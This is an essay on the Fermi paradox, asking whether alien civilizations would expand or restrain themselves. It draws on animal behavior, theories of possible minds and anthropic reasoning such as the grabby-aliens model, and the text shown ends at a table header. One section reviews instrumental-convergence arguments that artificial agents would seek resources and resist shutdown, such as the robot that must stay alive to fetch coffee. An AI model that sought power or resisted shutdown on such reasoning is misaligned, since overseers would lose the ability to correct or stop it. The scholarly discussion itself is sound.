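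Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, warn against treating birds like crows as "feathered apes", because the label makes apes the standard for judging other minds. Similar behavior may come from different ways of sensing and thinking. If a crow solves a puzzle designed for apes, we learn little about whether its descendants would want to build empires as humans have.

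Octopuses differ from us even more. Most of their neurons are in their arms, which keep exploring for a while after being cut off. Barton and Barrett stress that octopuses are mainly solitary and short-lived. A female common octopus may lay more than 100,000 eggs, guard them until they hatch and then die, and the young drift away. If such an animal built ships, it might scatter huge numbers of offspring without caring what became of them. By Rogers's formula, with one generation a year, a benefit would lose half its value for each year it was delayed.

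But an octopus like that would almost certainly never build a ship, because it dies before it can teach its young anything. Its descendants would first have to live longer and raise fewer young, and those changes would remove the traits the forecast depends on.

Colonies of social insects range from ten members to 20 million, depending on the species, and most members do not normally breed, according to VPM's *Excerpt* (2008). In 2002, Tatiana Giraud and colleagues described a population of Argentine ants that stretched some 6,000 kilometers along the coast of southern Europe, in which ants from distant nests accepted one another. Although these ants have enough company, they attack outsiders and have displaced many native species.

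The descendants of ants might strictly limit who may breed while the colony took every world it could reach. They might also accept losses that humans would not, such as sending a thousand ships so that one survived, since most of the crew would never have had young anyway. Of these animals, ants show most clearly that individuals' self-denial can help a colony expand. But ants cooperate largely through kinship and chemical signals, and a species that replaced these with language and argument might also lose its members' obedience.

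### Would technology require a social species?

Technological species may differ from each other less than these animals do, because almost no animals develop technology. Döbler and Carbon (2024) argue in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs* that technology visible from other stars probably requires coordination, a division of work and ways to pass on knowledge. If so, all species with such technology would share these traits.

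Simple arithmetic supports the idea that complex skills last longer when more people learn them. Suppose a craft has 50 steps and a pupil has a 98% chance of learning each step correctly. The pupil masters the whole craft 36% of the time. With five pupils in each generation, the chance that at least one masters it is 90%, but the chance that the craft survives for 100 generations is only about 1 in 58,000. With 20 pupils in each generation, the chance that it survives that long is about 99%. A species that lives in small, hostile groups would keep losing its inventions, so a species with advanced technology is more likely to be one whose members tolerate many others and learn from them.

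Social life may also favor large brains directly. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, describes dolphins and primates as evolving similar intelligence because of similar social pressures, despite their very different surroundings. Octopuses evolved large brains without much social life, but they have no technology, so they don't show that a species could develop technology without it.

Wilson very much doubted a still stronger possibility, that only one route leads to culture. In that case, an animal might need to communicate by sight and sound, have a brain of at least ten billion neurons and live in something like mammalian society, and all civilizations would be roughly human in form. His termites show why technology may require less than this. A species could pass on knowledge by scent if the signals were rich enough, and a colony of sisters could cooperate without any concern for reputation.

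Some human traits are therefore more likely than others in technological species elsewhere. Such a species seems to need a long period of learning, some curiosity and some way to stop cheating. Hostility to outsiders does not seem necessary, and neither does care for strangers if a single family can number in the millions. A technological species could probably make and enforce rules, but whether it used them to limit its territory would depend on traits that technology does not require.

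### Unusually cooperative or unusually expansive?

If humans are unusually cooperative for a technological species, typical civilizations would find it harder than we do to share a resource or keep a treaty. Restraint by agreement would then be rarer than we would expect from human history. But these civilizations would also find it harder to build starships, which takes the same cooperation.

If humans are unusually expansive, Hart's comparison with human colonization would be misleading, because most civilizations might stay where they were, like Neanderthals or bonobos. Döbler and Carbon criticize him for treating what one species did as a reason to expect the same from another. They also point out that behavior that helped a species on a planet may not help it in space. A species might gain nothing by sending its children to another star, even if its ancestors gained by walking into the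 next valley.

The argument about the number of pupils gives Hart a partial reply. If technology depends on large, connected populations, then most technological species have probably grown in number on their own planet, even if without conquest. Species whose populations always stayed small would tend not to develop far enough to build a radio. But population growth on a planet does not imply expansion between the stars, and human birth rates fell just as spaceflight became possible.

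Hart's argument also requires less similarity between minds than his critics suggest, because it requires only one species that wants to leave home. If ancestry makes technological minds very different, most may have no such wish, but the greater variety also makes it more likely that at least one does.

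## How different from human minds could other intelligences be?

Minds from other planets might differ from ours far more than an ant's or an octopus's does. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a paper about the set of all minds that could exist. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this space includes the minds of animals and extraterrestrials, of creatures that could have evolved but never did, and of every artificial intelligence someone could build.

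### Two ways to map the space of minds

Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. In *The Book of Minds*, Philip Ball (2022) quotes his view that the space of possible minds "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Sloman expected it to have many sharp divisions, and he proposed to map them by listing what each kind of mind can and cannot do. Such a map would not give a single measure of how much an alien mind differs from ours. For example, restraint may depend on foreseeing a shortage long in advance and on keeping a promise when nobody is watching, and a mind could have either ability without the other.

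Sloman later paired the space of designs with a "niche space", which contains the different sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He expected that no single design would suit them all. A mind that suits a solitary hunter might be useless in a crowded colony, and vice versa, so ranking the two on one scale makes little sense.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, redraws a simpler map he first published in 2016. It places minds by how humanlike they are and by their capacity for consciousness. Humans rank high on both and a brick ranks low on both. Shanahan leaves the corner for minds that are highly conscious but not at all humanlike empty, and calls it the "void of inscrutability". He argues that if we could make no sense of a being's behavior, we would have no basis for calling it conscious, so it would have to go next to the brick, however complex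 its behavior. He doesn't claim that nothing so strange could exist.

Shanahan grants that the map is philosophically dubious and serves a rhetorical purpose. It is also of limited use for predicting expansion, because a fleet of inscrutable machines taking apart the asteroid belt would be placed beside the brick, even though it would matter a great deal to Hart's argument. Shanahan tends to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. If he is right, a civilization could settle the Galaxy without experiencing anything.

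Sloman's approach is more helpful here because it separates abilities that people tend to treat as one. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain that writers often confuse human intelligence with human psychology in general. They say nobody knows how humanlike the psychology of a generally intelligent being has to be. A species might solve problems as well as we do without being ambitious, easily bored or afraid of death.

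Some possible minds might not be individuals in our sense. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) discusses hypothetical minds that run on vast swarms of computers in space. If the parts of a swarm can communicate fast enough, it could work as one mind. Otherwise it would be more like an ecosystem of loosely connected smaller minds that follow different strategies. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, which is a long time for anything that thinks quickly. If one part of such a swarm decided to stop expanding, the rest would not have to follow. The parts would need something like the herders' rules before the whole swarm could restrain itself.

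### Why people expect other minds to be like theirs

In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, diagrams what he calls mind design space. He puts all humans in a "tiny little dot" inside a much larger region of minds that humans might one day become. That region sits inside the far larger space of minds in general.

He makes the dot so small because humans reproduce sexually. A complex organ needs many genes that work together, and each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. Suppose a tenth gene is useful only to someone who also has nine others. If half of the population has each of the nine, and people inherit them independently, the tenth gene helps about one in 512 of its carriers, so selection barely favors it. If 99% of the population has each of the nine, it helps about 91% of its carriers and can spread quickly. Complex machinery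 therefore tends to build up from parts that nearly everyone already has. People can differ in height or temper, but they can't have brains built to entirely different plans, because the parts would not fit together in their children.

In *Humans in Funny Suits* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky explains why we overlook how unusual our minds may be. The only complicated minds our ancestors had to predict were human. They could imagine themselves in the other person's place, which Yudkowsky calls "empathic inference", because both brains worked the same way. This works so well that people hardly notice doing it, and they keep doing it when they imagine beings whose minds work differently. For example, green-skinned aliens in films still show anger the way humans do.

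*Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about artificial agents, whose bodies, senses and needs could all differ from ours. These agents might also be able to copy their minds easily. An agent with a recent copy at home would lose only its latest memories if its starship blew up. Sagan and Newman's reasoning that long-lived beings would be too cautious to travel would not apply to it, though it seems natural to humans because we cannot be restored from a copy.

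The argument from sexual reproduction is convincing about uniformity within a species, but it doesn't establish how much two species differ. Yudkowsky himself asks whether this uniformity would hold for aliens that exchange small bits of genetic material, as bacteria do, or live in colonies. Members of one species can also behave very differently. The Japanese officials who banned foreign travel had the same kind of brain as the colonists who crossed the Appalachians against orders.

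In his reply to the essay, Hanson called a general warning against assuming aliens are like us very weak advice. People who are told only that their judgment may be biased can just become less certain of everything. It is more useful to tell them that their judgment is bad when they are drunk, because then they know when to distrust it. Hanson wanted to know which features or kinds of situation are most likely to mislead us.

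Yudkowsky's explanation suggests a partial answer: we are most likely to go wrong about features that all humans share, because we have never met anyone without them. People disagree about whether to have large families or conquer their neighbors, so we can easily imagine aliens on either side. We are less likely to notice when we assume that aliens get bored, or that they believe their own descendants matter more than a stranger's. A species that never got bored would have one less reason to leave home, and a forecast based on human curiosity would miss this.

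### A large space can have a small inhabited part

How likely an alien mind is to fall outside the human dot in the diagram depends on how the alien came about, and aliens don't arise by random selection from all possible minds. The diagram alone therefore can't show that an alien mind would almost certainly fall outside the dot, though Alignment Forum's *Mind Design Space* (2009) comes close to this conclusion when it says that we can't expect "a random alien or AI" to share our standard emotions.

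There are about 141 trillion ways to arrange ten letters of the alphabet, if letters can repeat. Perhaps 40,000 of them are English words, or one in 3.5 billion. Yet nearly every ten-letter string in an English library is a word, because people wrote the books to say something.

The same can happen with minds. Suppose that a million designs are possible and 100 of them are humanlike. If every design is equally likely to arise, one mind in 10,000 is humanlike. If evolution is 5,000 times as likely to produce each humanlike design as each of the others, about a third of all minds are humanlike, even though the number of possible designs is the same. Conversely, if 90% of the designs were humanlike but each was only a thousandth as likely to arise as any other design, fewer than 1% of actual minds would be humanlike.

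Yampolskiy (2014) argues in *The Universe of Minds* that the number of possible minds is infinite. If so, the share that are humanlike may have no definite value. He treats every mind as a piece of software, so in principle one could list them all, but the share would then depend on the order of the list. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when they are listed in the usual order. If they are listed with two even numbers after each odd one, as 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12 and so on, every number still appears once, but about two thirds of any long stretch from the start are even. Estimating the share of minds that are humanlike therefore requires first specifying what produces minds.

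Real minds seem to be clustered. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) compare living things without nerve cells, animals with brains, and combinations of humans and machines. In each case they find groups of similar systems with large empty regions between them, which they attribute to evolutionary accidents, physical constraints and the limits of design. A kind of mind that physics rules out should be missing everywhere, but one that is missing from Earth by accident may be common elsewhere. A map of minds on Earth does not by itself show which cause explains a particular gap.

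Yudkowsky's diagram is therefore good evidence that a mind could be very unlike ours, but it provides no evidence about how common such minds are. Their frequency depends on whether the conditions in which minds arise tend to produce the same few designs, as some writers believe.

### Would scarcity lead to similar concepts?

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that aliens would think enough like us for conversation to be possible. All problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials. They cannot try everything, so they need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to compare the resources that different options require, and to remember what worked. Minsky thought any intelligence that kept improving would also find certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because they are much simpler than any others that do the same job.

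He supported this with an experiment in which he and a colleague examined the behavior of thousands of the smallest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did something more interesting were, in effect, counting. If a blind search through simple processes keeps turning up counting, evolution on another planet might produce it too.

In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) accept that there are strong arguments for problem-solving mechanisms that all intelligences share. But they doubt that aliens must see the world through the same mathematics and physics as we do, because biology and social life shape how any being learns about the world. They imagine aliens so different from us that they would fail to notice our intelligence, just as we would fail to notice human-level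 intelligence in a fish.

This may be true of some intelligent beings, but it is less plausible for those that could come here. To arrive, a crew must be able to work out how much fuel it needs to slow down, whatever its social life is like. The concepts Minsky expected other intelligences to share with us are also the ones they would need in order to agree on restraint. A species that can recognize that a stock is limited, compare the resources that different choices require and remember who took what could understand a fishing quota.

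It might still not want one. Minsky's argument is about the concepts a mind uses, which can serve opposite aims. The villagers of Törbel calculated how to limit the number of cows, and a herder who wants to cheat can use the same calculations to see what an extra cow would bring him. Scarcity may make other minds understandable to us without making them greedy or restrained.

### Would almost any goal lead to expansion?

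A different argument is meant to predict a mind's behavior even if we know nothing about its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced artificial systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their designers had built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 to intelligent agents of any kind. Both thought that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the well-known example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee. The robot can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

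Bostrom applied the argument to space. He suggested that a mind that cared only about its home planet would still have a use for the rest of the Galaxy, because it could build computers there to work out how best to look after the planet, and defenses to protect it. A civilization with no urge to expand might therefore expand anyway. If this is right, whether a civilization expands depends little on what kind of mind it has.

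Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that resources would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice one for another. A civilization could likewise see that settling a second planet would make its first one safer, and still leave the second alone because it wanted other worlds to stay wild.

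#### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument. They considered agents that move between states and collect a reward in each, and proved that for most ways of assigning the rewards, agents do better by keeping more options open.

As a simplified example, suppose a civilization can stay home, which leads to one outcome, or build starships and later choose one of three stars. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. In 18 of these, the highest reward is at one of the stars, so the civilization should build the ships. If we have no idea what it wants, it seems we should assume a 75% chance that it leaves.

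Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one describes the options. In Turner's model, an agent that lets someone shut it down ends up in a single state forever. Thorstad replaces this state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep, for example. The theorem now implies that most agents would prefer Dreamland. Likewise, suppose the civilization above could live at home in nine different ways, and building starships ruled them all out. Nine of the twelve outcomes would then be at home, and the chance of its leaving would fall to 25%.

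A defender could answer that building starships usually doesn't rule out life at home. A civilization that has both can choose among all twelve outcomes, so the ships can only add to its options. This is a good answer if the ships use few resources. But if they use up resources that life at home needs, or if the colonists might return as enemies, expansion removes some options while adding others.

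Thorstad also argues that we can learn little from the count about how any actual agent will behave. An agent that wants to stay home acts on that goal, even if most ways of reshuffling its rewards would have sent it elsewhere. The reshuffled goals would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Counting possible goals, like measuring the size of the space of minds, does not show which ones evolution or an engineer is likely to produce.

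Tarsney defends the counting as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about a mind's goals, we have no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another to be its favorite. That is fair, but we know a little more about evolved species, which are likely to care about things like food, safety and offspring.

#### What survives the criticism

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) also asked what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to keep their desires unchanged, to prefer choices that leave less to chance, and to prefer choices that give them more options later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources. The last two tendencies can conflict for a civilization deciding whether to build starships. Colonies would give it more options later, but what happens to a colony a thousand light-years away is largely up to chance,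 at least from the point of view of those who stayed behind.

Tarsney sees more truth in the original claim. He argues that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that seeking it often doesn't settle which option to choose. Suppose a civilization can reach either a star with plenty of metal or a star with plenty of light. Neither star gives it more power in general, because which one is more useful depends on what the civilization wants to make. Tarsney expects the argument to predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

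A civilization alone in an empty galaxy would gain nearly absolute power by expanding only if it could rely on its colonists or probes to keep its goals. Nobody could stop it at first, but colonists too distant to govern could become its first rivals.

#### Goals that can be satisfied, and short horizons

Some goals can be satisfied with limited resources. A civilization that wants to keep one forest alive has less use for a second star than one that wants as many forests as possible. Bostrom replies that extra resources could always make success a little more certain. But the gain soon becomes tiny, as with Vallstrom's refuges, and even a small drawback may then outweigh it. A mind that wanted only the forest's survival would care about no drawback except risks to the forest, so it might keep building defenses forever. Whether a goal that can be satisfied leads to restraint therefore depends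 on whether the mind has other goals that expansion would harm. Evolved animals normally have many goals, so a mind with only one is easier to imagine as an artificial one.

Whether an intelligence expands also depends on its patience. Turner and colleagues conjectured that their agents would gather resources at the expense of others if they hardly discounted the future. Suppose a colony would repay ten times its cost after 1,000 years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the repayment is worth 3.7 times the cost today, so the colony is worth founding. At Rogers's rate of 2.3% for humans, the repayment is worth about a billionth of the cost.

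Short time horizons limit a species' territory more than its use of resources. An impatient species would have little reason to establish a colony it will never hear from, but strong reason to strip its own planet, where the returns come quickly.

Instrumental convergence therefore gives patient minds a reason to acquire more resources, but it doesn't imply that all minds will expand. The reason is strongest if their goals have no limit and nothing else they value weighs against doing so. Anyone who explains the Fermi paradox by restraint would still have to show both that a species lacks an urge to spread and that it has no other use for the resources it would find.

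### Projection in both directions

According to Djorgovski (2026), in *Imagining the Alien*, almost everyone who imagines aliens borrows from life on Earth and from human history and psychology. Critics of Hart and Hanson often make this charge against the idea of expanding civilizations. Szocik and Abylkasymova, for example, think we wrongly assume that aliens plan, fight and conquer as we do, and that they want a technological civilization at all. Hart did invite the charge when he compared the settlement of the Galaxy with our colonization of the Earth, and his readers lived in a world that European empires had recently shaped.

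But people can just as easily project human ideals onto other species. Wynne-Edwards thought animals limited their families for the common good, though selection on individuals was enough to explain their behavior. Writers who expect old civilizations to be wise, peaceful and indifferent to wealth describe something close to a human saint. Sagan and Newman made their case for peaceful survivors during the Cold War, when many people hoped that humanity would learn to live in peace too.

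How people imagine aliens changes with their surroundings. A commenter on *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* contrasts the hopeful outlook of Sagan's generation with that of present-day writers who expect aggressively expanding superintelligences, and wonders whether the newer view is just as much a product of its time. Hopeful and frightening aliens can also come from the same period. *E.T.*, about a gentle botanist who wants to go home, and *The Thing*, about a creature that absorbs people, opened in American cinemas in the same month of 1982.

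An idea that comes from human experience can still be true. We can test how much the cases for expansion and restraint depend on that experience by removing the human examples from each. The case for expansion loses less, because even without colonial history it is supported by the cane toads, the beetles and the plants, and by the argument that resources are useful for many goals. If we set aside human ideals, the case for restraint still has Kerr's prudent phages and the egg-eating workers, but these depend on local migration or close policing, which are hard to imagine between stars. But toads and beetles do not deliberate, and humans are the only example either side has of minds that choose on reflection.

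Some people hope that artificial intelligence can fill this gap. Djorgovski calls it effectively an alien intelligence that may give us insights into extraterrestrial ones, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares it to the discovery of other planets, which showed that ours was not the center of everything. The best-known systems are language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text that people wrote. If such a model praises exploration or proposes a fair division of a fishery, it may be repeating what it learned from us, so its answer does not count as an independent case. Later training changes the models, but people choose that training too. Their differences from us are more informative than their similarities. Shanahan points out that the language models he discusses are very humanlike in their use of language but otherwise stranger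 than a bee or an octopus. They have no body, and one could stop the computation between two words for a year without changing the next word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it is produced by a fundamentally different process. Such AI may show that a mind can work in an unhuman way, but as long as it starts from human writing, it cannot show what a mind that had never learned from us would want.

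## Is the one intelligent species we know a biased sample?

Humans are still the only independent case of an intelligent species. Someone who draws one red ball from a bag knows that the bag held at least one, but not how many more. In the same way, human history proves that an intelligent species can colonize a whole planet, but it is weak evidence of how many others would.

Our case is also not a random sample. We study humans because we are human, and a planet without intelligent life has nobody on it to study anything. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can find themselves only in situations that contain observers.

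Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that our existence is very weak evidence about how many civilizations there are. Suppose observers could arise on a million planets. If each planet has a one in a hundred chance of producing them, about 10,000 civilizations arise on average, and observers are practically certain to appear somewhere. If the chance is one in a million, only one civilization arises on average, but the probability that observers appear somewhere is still 63%. Our existence therefore favors the first theory over the second by a factor of only 1.6.

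### Most observers belong to large species

Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption for such cases. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class, which is the group of observers you might have been for the purposes of the argument.

Suppose nine restrained species have one billion members each and one expansive species has 91 billion. Only one species in ten is expansive, but 91% of observers belong to it. Observers should therefore expect to find themselves in a populous species even if most species are restrained. Expansion here means growth in numbers, so a species that crowded a single planet would count as expansive.

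This makes the human record less informative. In a second galaxy, where nine species in ten are expansive, 99.9% of observers would belong to expansive species. Humans have multiplied enormously, but a random observer would probably belong to such a species in either galaxy, so our case favors the second by a factor of only 1.1. Picking a species at random and finding it expansive would have favored the second by nine to one. A restrained human history would have been far more informative than our actual one, favoring the first galaxy by about 74 to one.

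Restrained species might also last longer. If each of the nine lasts a million years and the expansive one lasts only 10,000, about 91% of all the observers who ever live belong to restrained species. But at any given time there would be 900 restrained species for every expansive one, so the expansive species' share of observers, about 9%, would still be about 80 times their share of species.

The result depends on whom we count. The reference class might include chimpanzees, people not yet born or artificial minds. If ants had a civilization, we would have to decide whether to count the ants or the colonies. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* rejects this kind of reasoning as too ambiguous to be useful.

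We could also count whole civilizations. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) imagine equal numbers of large and small civilizations, none of which knows its own size. Each has one astronomer who is about to learn its size. If the large ones have nine million members and the small ones have one million, an ordinary citizen should be 90% confident of living in a large one. The astronomer should be only 50% confident, because half of all astronomers live in small ones. Humanity's knowledge of the universe is a collective achievement, which is a reason for us to think like the astronomer, and if we do, the size effect disappears.

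### Simpson's small planets and heavy aliens

In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, Simpson (2015) used the size effect to predict what other inhabited planets are like. He notes that over 98% of people live in a country larger than the median one. If the same is true of planets, ours probably produces observers faster than most.

One case is normally not enough to estimate how much a group varies, but a biased case can set a limit. Simpson compares this to throwing a die with unknown numbers on its faces, loaded so that each face's chance of coming up is proportional to its number. If the die lands on a six, the other faces probably have similar or lower numbers.

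In Simpson's calculation, the bias toward a species is proportional to its population divided by its average lifespan, which is roughly the number of births per year. He assumed that population density does not depend on a planet's size, so a planet with twice the Earth's radius has four times the population on average. He concluded with 95% confidence that a given inhabited planet has a radius less than 1.2 times the Earth's. The limit falls to 0.9 if inhabited planets vary more in size, and rises to 1.4 if they also need at least half the Earth's radius to keep their water. In one illustration, the typical civilization has 15 million members.

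He applied the same method to body weight. Heavier animals live at lower densities and have longer lives, so he assumed that births per year are inversely proportional to weight. Starting from a human weight of 70 kilograms, he estimated that the median body weight among intelligent species is 314 kilograms, about that of a polar bear, and that a given species has a 95% chance of exceeding 25 kilograms.

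The 314 kilograms depend heavily on how much Simpson assumed species vary. Suppose the weights follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve for the logarithm of weight, with standard deviation σ. If 70 kilograms is the median weight among observers, the median among species is

70 × e^(σ²) kilograms

Simpson allowed σ to range from 0.5, the figure for great apes, to 3. The median species weighs 90 kilograms at 0.5, 190 kilograms at 1, and more than 500 tonnes at 3, which is heavier than any animal known from Earth. The direction of the effect is much more believable than the estimated weight.

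Simpson complained in his paper that the main online archive for physics had refused for several months to list it under astrophysics. He later used similar reasoning to predict how common ocean-covered planets are, relying on a single model of the selection effect. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) finds considerable uncertainty in the later work's assumptions and compares four models instead.

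Even if Simpson is right that most civilizations have small populations, this would not show that they restrain themselves. A species might have only 15 million members because its planet is small or its members are large.

### Did anyone pick us at random?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object that this approach treats us as if we had been selected at random, although no such selection took place. They call this the selection fallacy. Suppose one theory predicts that Jupiter has a thousand intelligent inhabitants for every human, and another predicts that it has none. On the first theory, an observer picked at random from the solar system has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human. A human who thought the theories equally likely, and reasoned as if picked at random, would therefore become 99.9% sure that Jupiter has no intelligent inhabitants, without looking at it.

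Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd. They argue that all we know is that there are humans on Earth, which both theories can predict equally well. They add that if finding oneself human were like a random draw, the two of them could count as two draws, raising the odds against life on Jupiter to about a million to one.

In their view, people are free to prefer theories that make us typical, but they should state this openly as a starting assumption. Assuming that we are typical has misled people before. In 1698 the astronomer Christiaan Huygens assumed the Earth was a typical planet and inferred that the other planets had inhabitants and some liquid that served as their water.

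Garriga and Vilenkin reply that we should consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence against it, because more people will then guess right than wrong. For example, according to Brewer and colleagues, someone born in Monaco who knew nothing about the size of any country might become 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. This person would be badly wrong, but few people are born in Monaco, which has about four in every million of the world's people, and people born in large countries would make the same kind of inference correctly.

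Brewer and colleagues also deny that the reasoning requires an actual random selection. A game-show contestant who has no idea which of three doors hides a prize gives each door a one in three chance, even if nobody chose the door at random. This answers the objection that nobody selected us, but it doesn't establish which observers to treat as equally likely.

Garriga and Vilenkin address the Jupiter example by adding the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, other things being equal, we should give more weight to theories with more observers, because they give each of us more chances to exist. The theory with inhabitants on Jupiter has 1,001 times as many observers, so its relative weight rises by a factor of 1,001. It then falls by the same factor when we learn that we are human. The two changes cancel, so we learn nothing about Jupiter from being human, as Hartle and Srednicki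 wanted.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, which is that it favors any theory that fills the universe with observers, even before anybody has looked for them. Brewer and colleagues show that a related method would make someone who had spent her whole life in a prison cell 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

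Others have tested the assumption that we are typical along with the theory. *Typicality Defended* (2007) accepts that a theory can be true even if it makes us atypical, but argues that properly calculated probabilities still favor typicality. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) treats how typical we are as a separate assumption that can compete with others. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) finds that, for any one theory, our observations are most probable if we are typical. When both the theory and the assumption can vary, a combination in which we are atypical sometimes makes them more probable.

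### Humanity's early date

Another argument, made by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983, starts from the observation that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligent life takes to evolve should be related to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time than the Sun lasts, we should have appeared much sooner. If it usually took about as long, that would be a strange coincidence. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we are a rare case in which it happened in time. The delay would come from hard steps, which are necessary stages of evolution so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

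Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build on Carter's idea. If intelligent life requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes all of them within time T is proportional to

Tⁿ

Suppose intelligent life requires two steps, each of which takes 100 billion years on average. The chance of completing both, in order, is about 1 in 800 in five billion years and about 1 in 200 in ten billion, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the chance. The chance of developing many cancers grows with time in a similar way, since they typically require six or seven rare mutations in one cell. Hanson and colleagues estimate from the timing of events on Earth that intelligent life took between three and twelve hard steps, with six as a middle value. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

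This makes our arrival look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as ours has a million times the chance of producing a civilization, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future. Humans would be among the first 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the first 1% if some stayed habitable for over a trillion.

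Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing a deadline. In their model, grabby civilizations expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises independently has to do so before then, so our date is no longer unusual. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. In the model, we see none of them because they expand at close to the speed of light, so their light arrives only shortly before they do.

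In this model, nearly all civilizations could restrain themselves, and the rare exceptions would still take over most of the universe. Hanson and colleagues consider civilizations that last a million years on average without becoming grabby. To expect that even one other such civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy, we have to assume that fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby.

### Were the steps really hard?

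The argument depends on hard steps, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills and colleagues, questions whether there were any. It proposes instead that conditions on Earth caused the delay. For example, complex animals could not have lived on the early Earth because its air had too little oxygen. Each step may have become likely once the environment allowed it, and humans may have appeared late because suitable conditions arose late.

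One reason to believe in hard steps is that some important evolutionary steps, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first organisms to take such a step might have occupied the available niches and kept others out. Earlier attempts might also have died out without leaving recognizable fossils. Biologists long thought that only the ancestors of algae and plants had turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if such a small group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of it.

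Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps, and they acknowledge that the five most popular candidates occurred at fairly even intervals, averaging 0.84 billion years, as the model predicts. But if the alternative is right, a planet that lasts ten times as long does not have a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Humanity would then look less early, and there would be less need for a deadline. Some need might remain, since some calculations without hard steps also find us moderately early if planets around small stars are habitable.

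The alternative also makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain by restraint. If intelligent life is a likely result of a planet's development, there have probably been more civilizations in the Galaxy, and every one of them would have had to limit its own expansion.

### Counting the members of grabby civilizations

Hanson and colleagues' reference class includes only civilizations that arise outside grabby territory. Philosophers have objected that a wider class reverses the result, because if grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers will live inside them.

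Suppose that 1,000 civilizations arise as early as ours. If grabby civilizations exist, they prevent any more from arising. If there are none, another 99,000 arise later. Suppose also that all of these civilizations have the same population before any become grabby. A random member of a civilization that is not yet grabby is then certain to live as early as we do if grabby civilizations exist, and has a 1% chance of doing so if there are none. Our early date therefore favors the existence of grabby civilizations by 100 to one.

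We can also count the members of grabby civilizations, assuming they outnumber everyone else by a million to one. Then only about one observer in a million is in a position like ours if grabby civilizations exist, compared with one in a hundred if they don't. The same date is now evidence against grabby civilizations by a factor of 10,000.

Hanson and colleagues could answer that we already know we don't live in a grabby civilization, so we may leave members of such civilizations out of the comparison. But we also know our date, and if we left out everyone with a different date for the same reason, there would be nothing left to explain.

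The same critics point out that the argument requires us to imagine knowing how long stars last without knowing when we live. It is hard to say how likely grabby civilizations would seem to someone in that position. The hypothesis also assumes at least five things: that these civilizations expand fast, survive, change what they occupy, prevent others from arising, and appear at dates that follow the power law. If each assumption is independent and has an 80% chance of being true, there is only a 33% chance that all five are.

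### Which conclusions survive a change of reference class?

The table shows how our evidence changes the odds in the two examples. The middle column compares the galaxy where nine in ten species are expansive to the galaxy where one in ten is. The right column compares a universe with grabby civilizations to one without them.

| We reason as if we were | Does our expansion favor the mostly expansive galaxy? | Does our date favor grabby civilizations? |
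|---|---|---|
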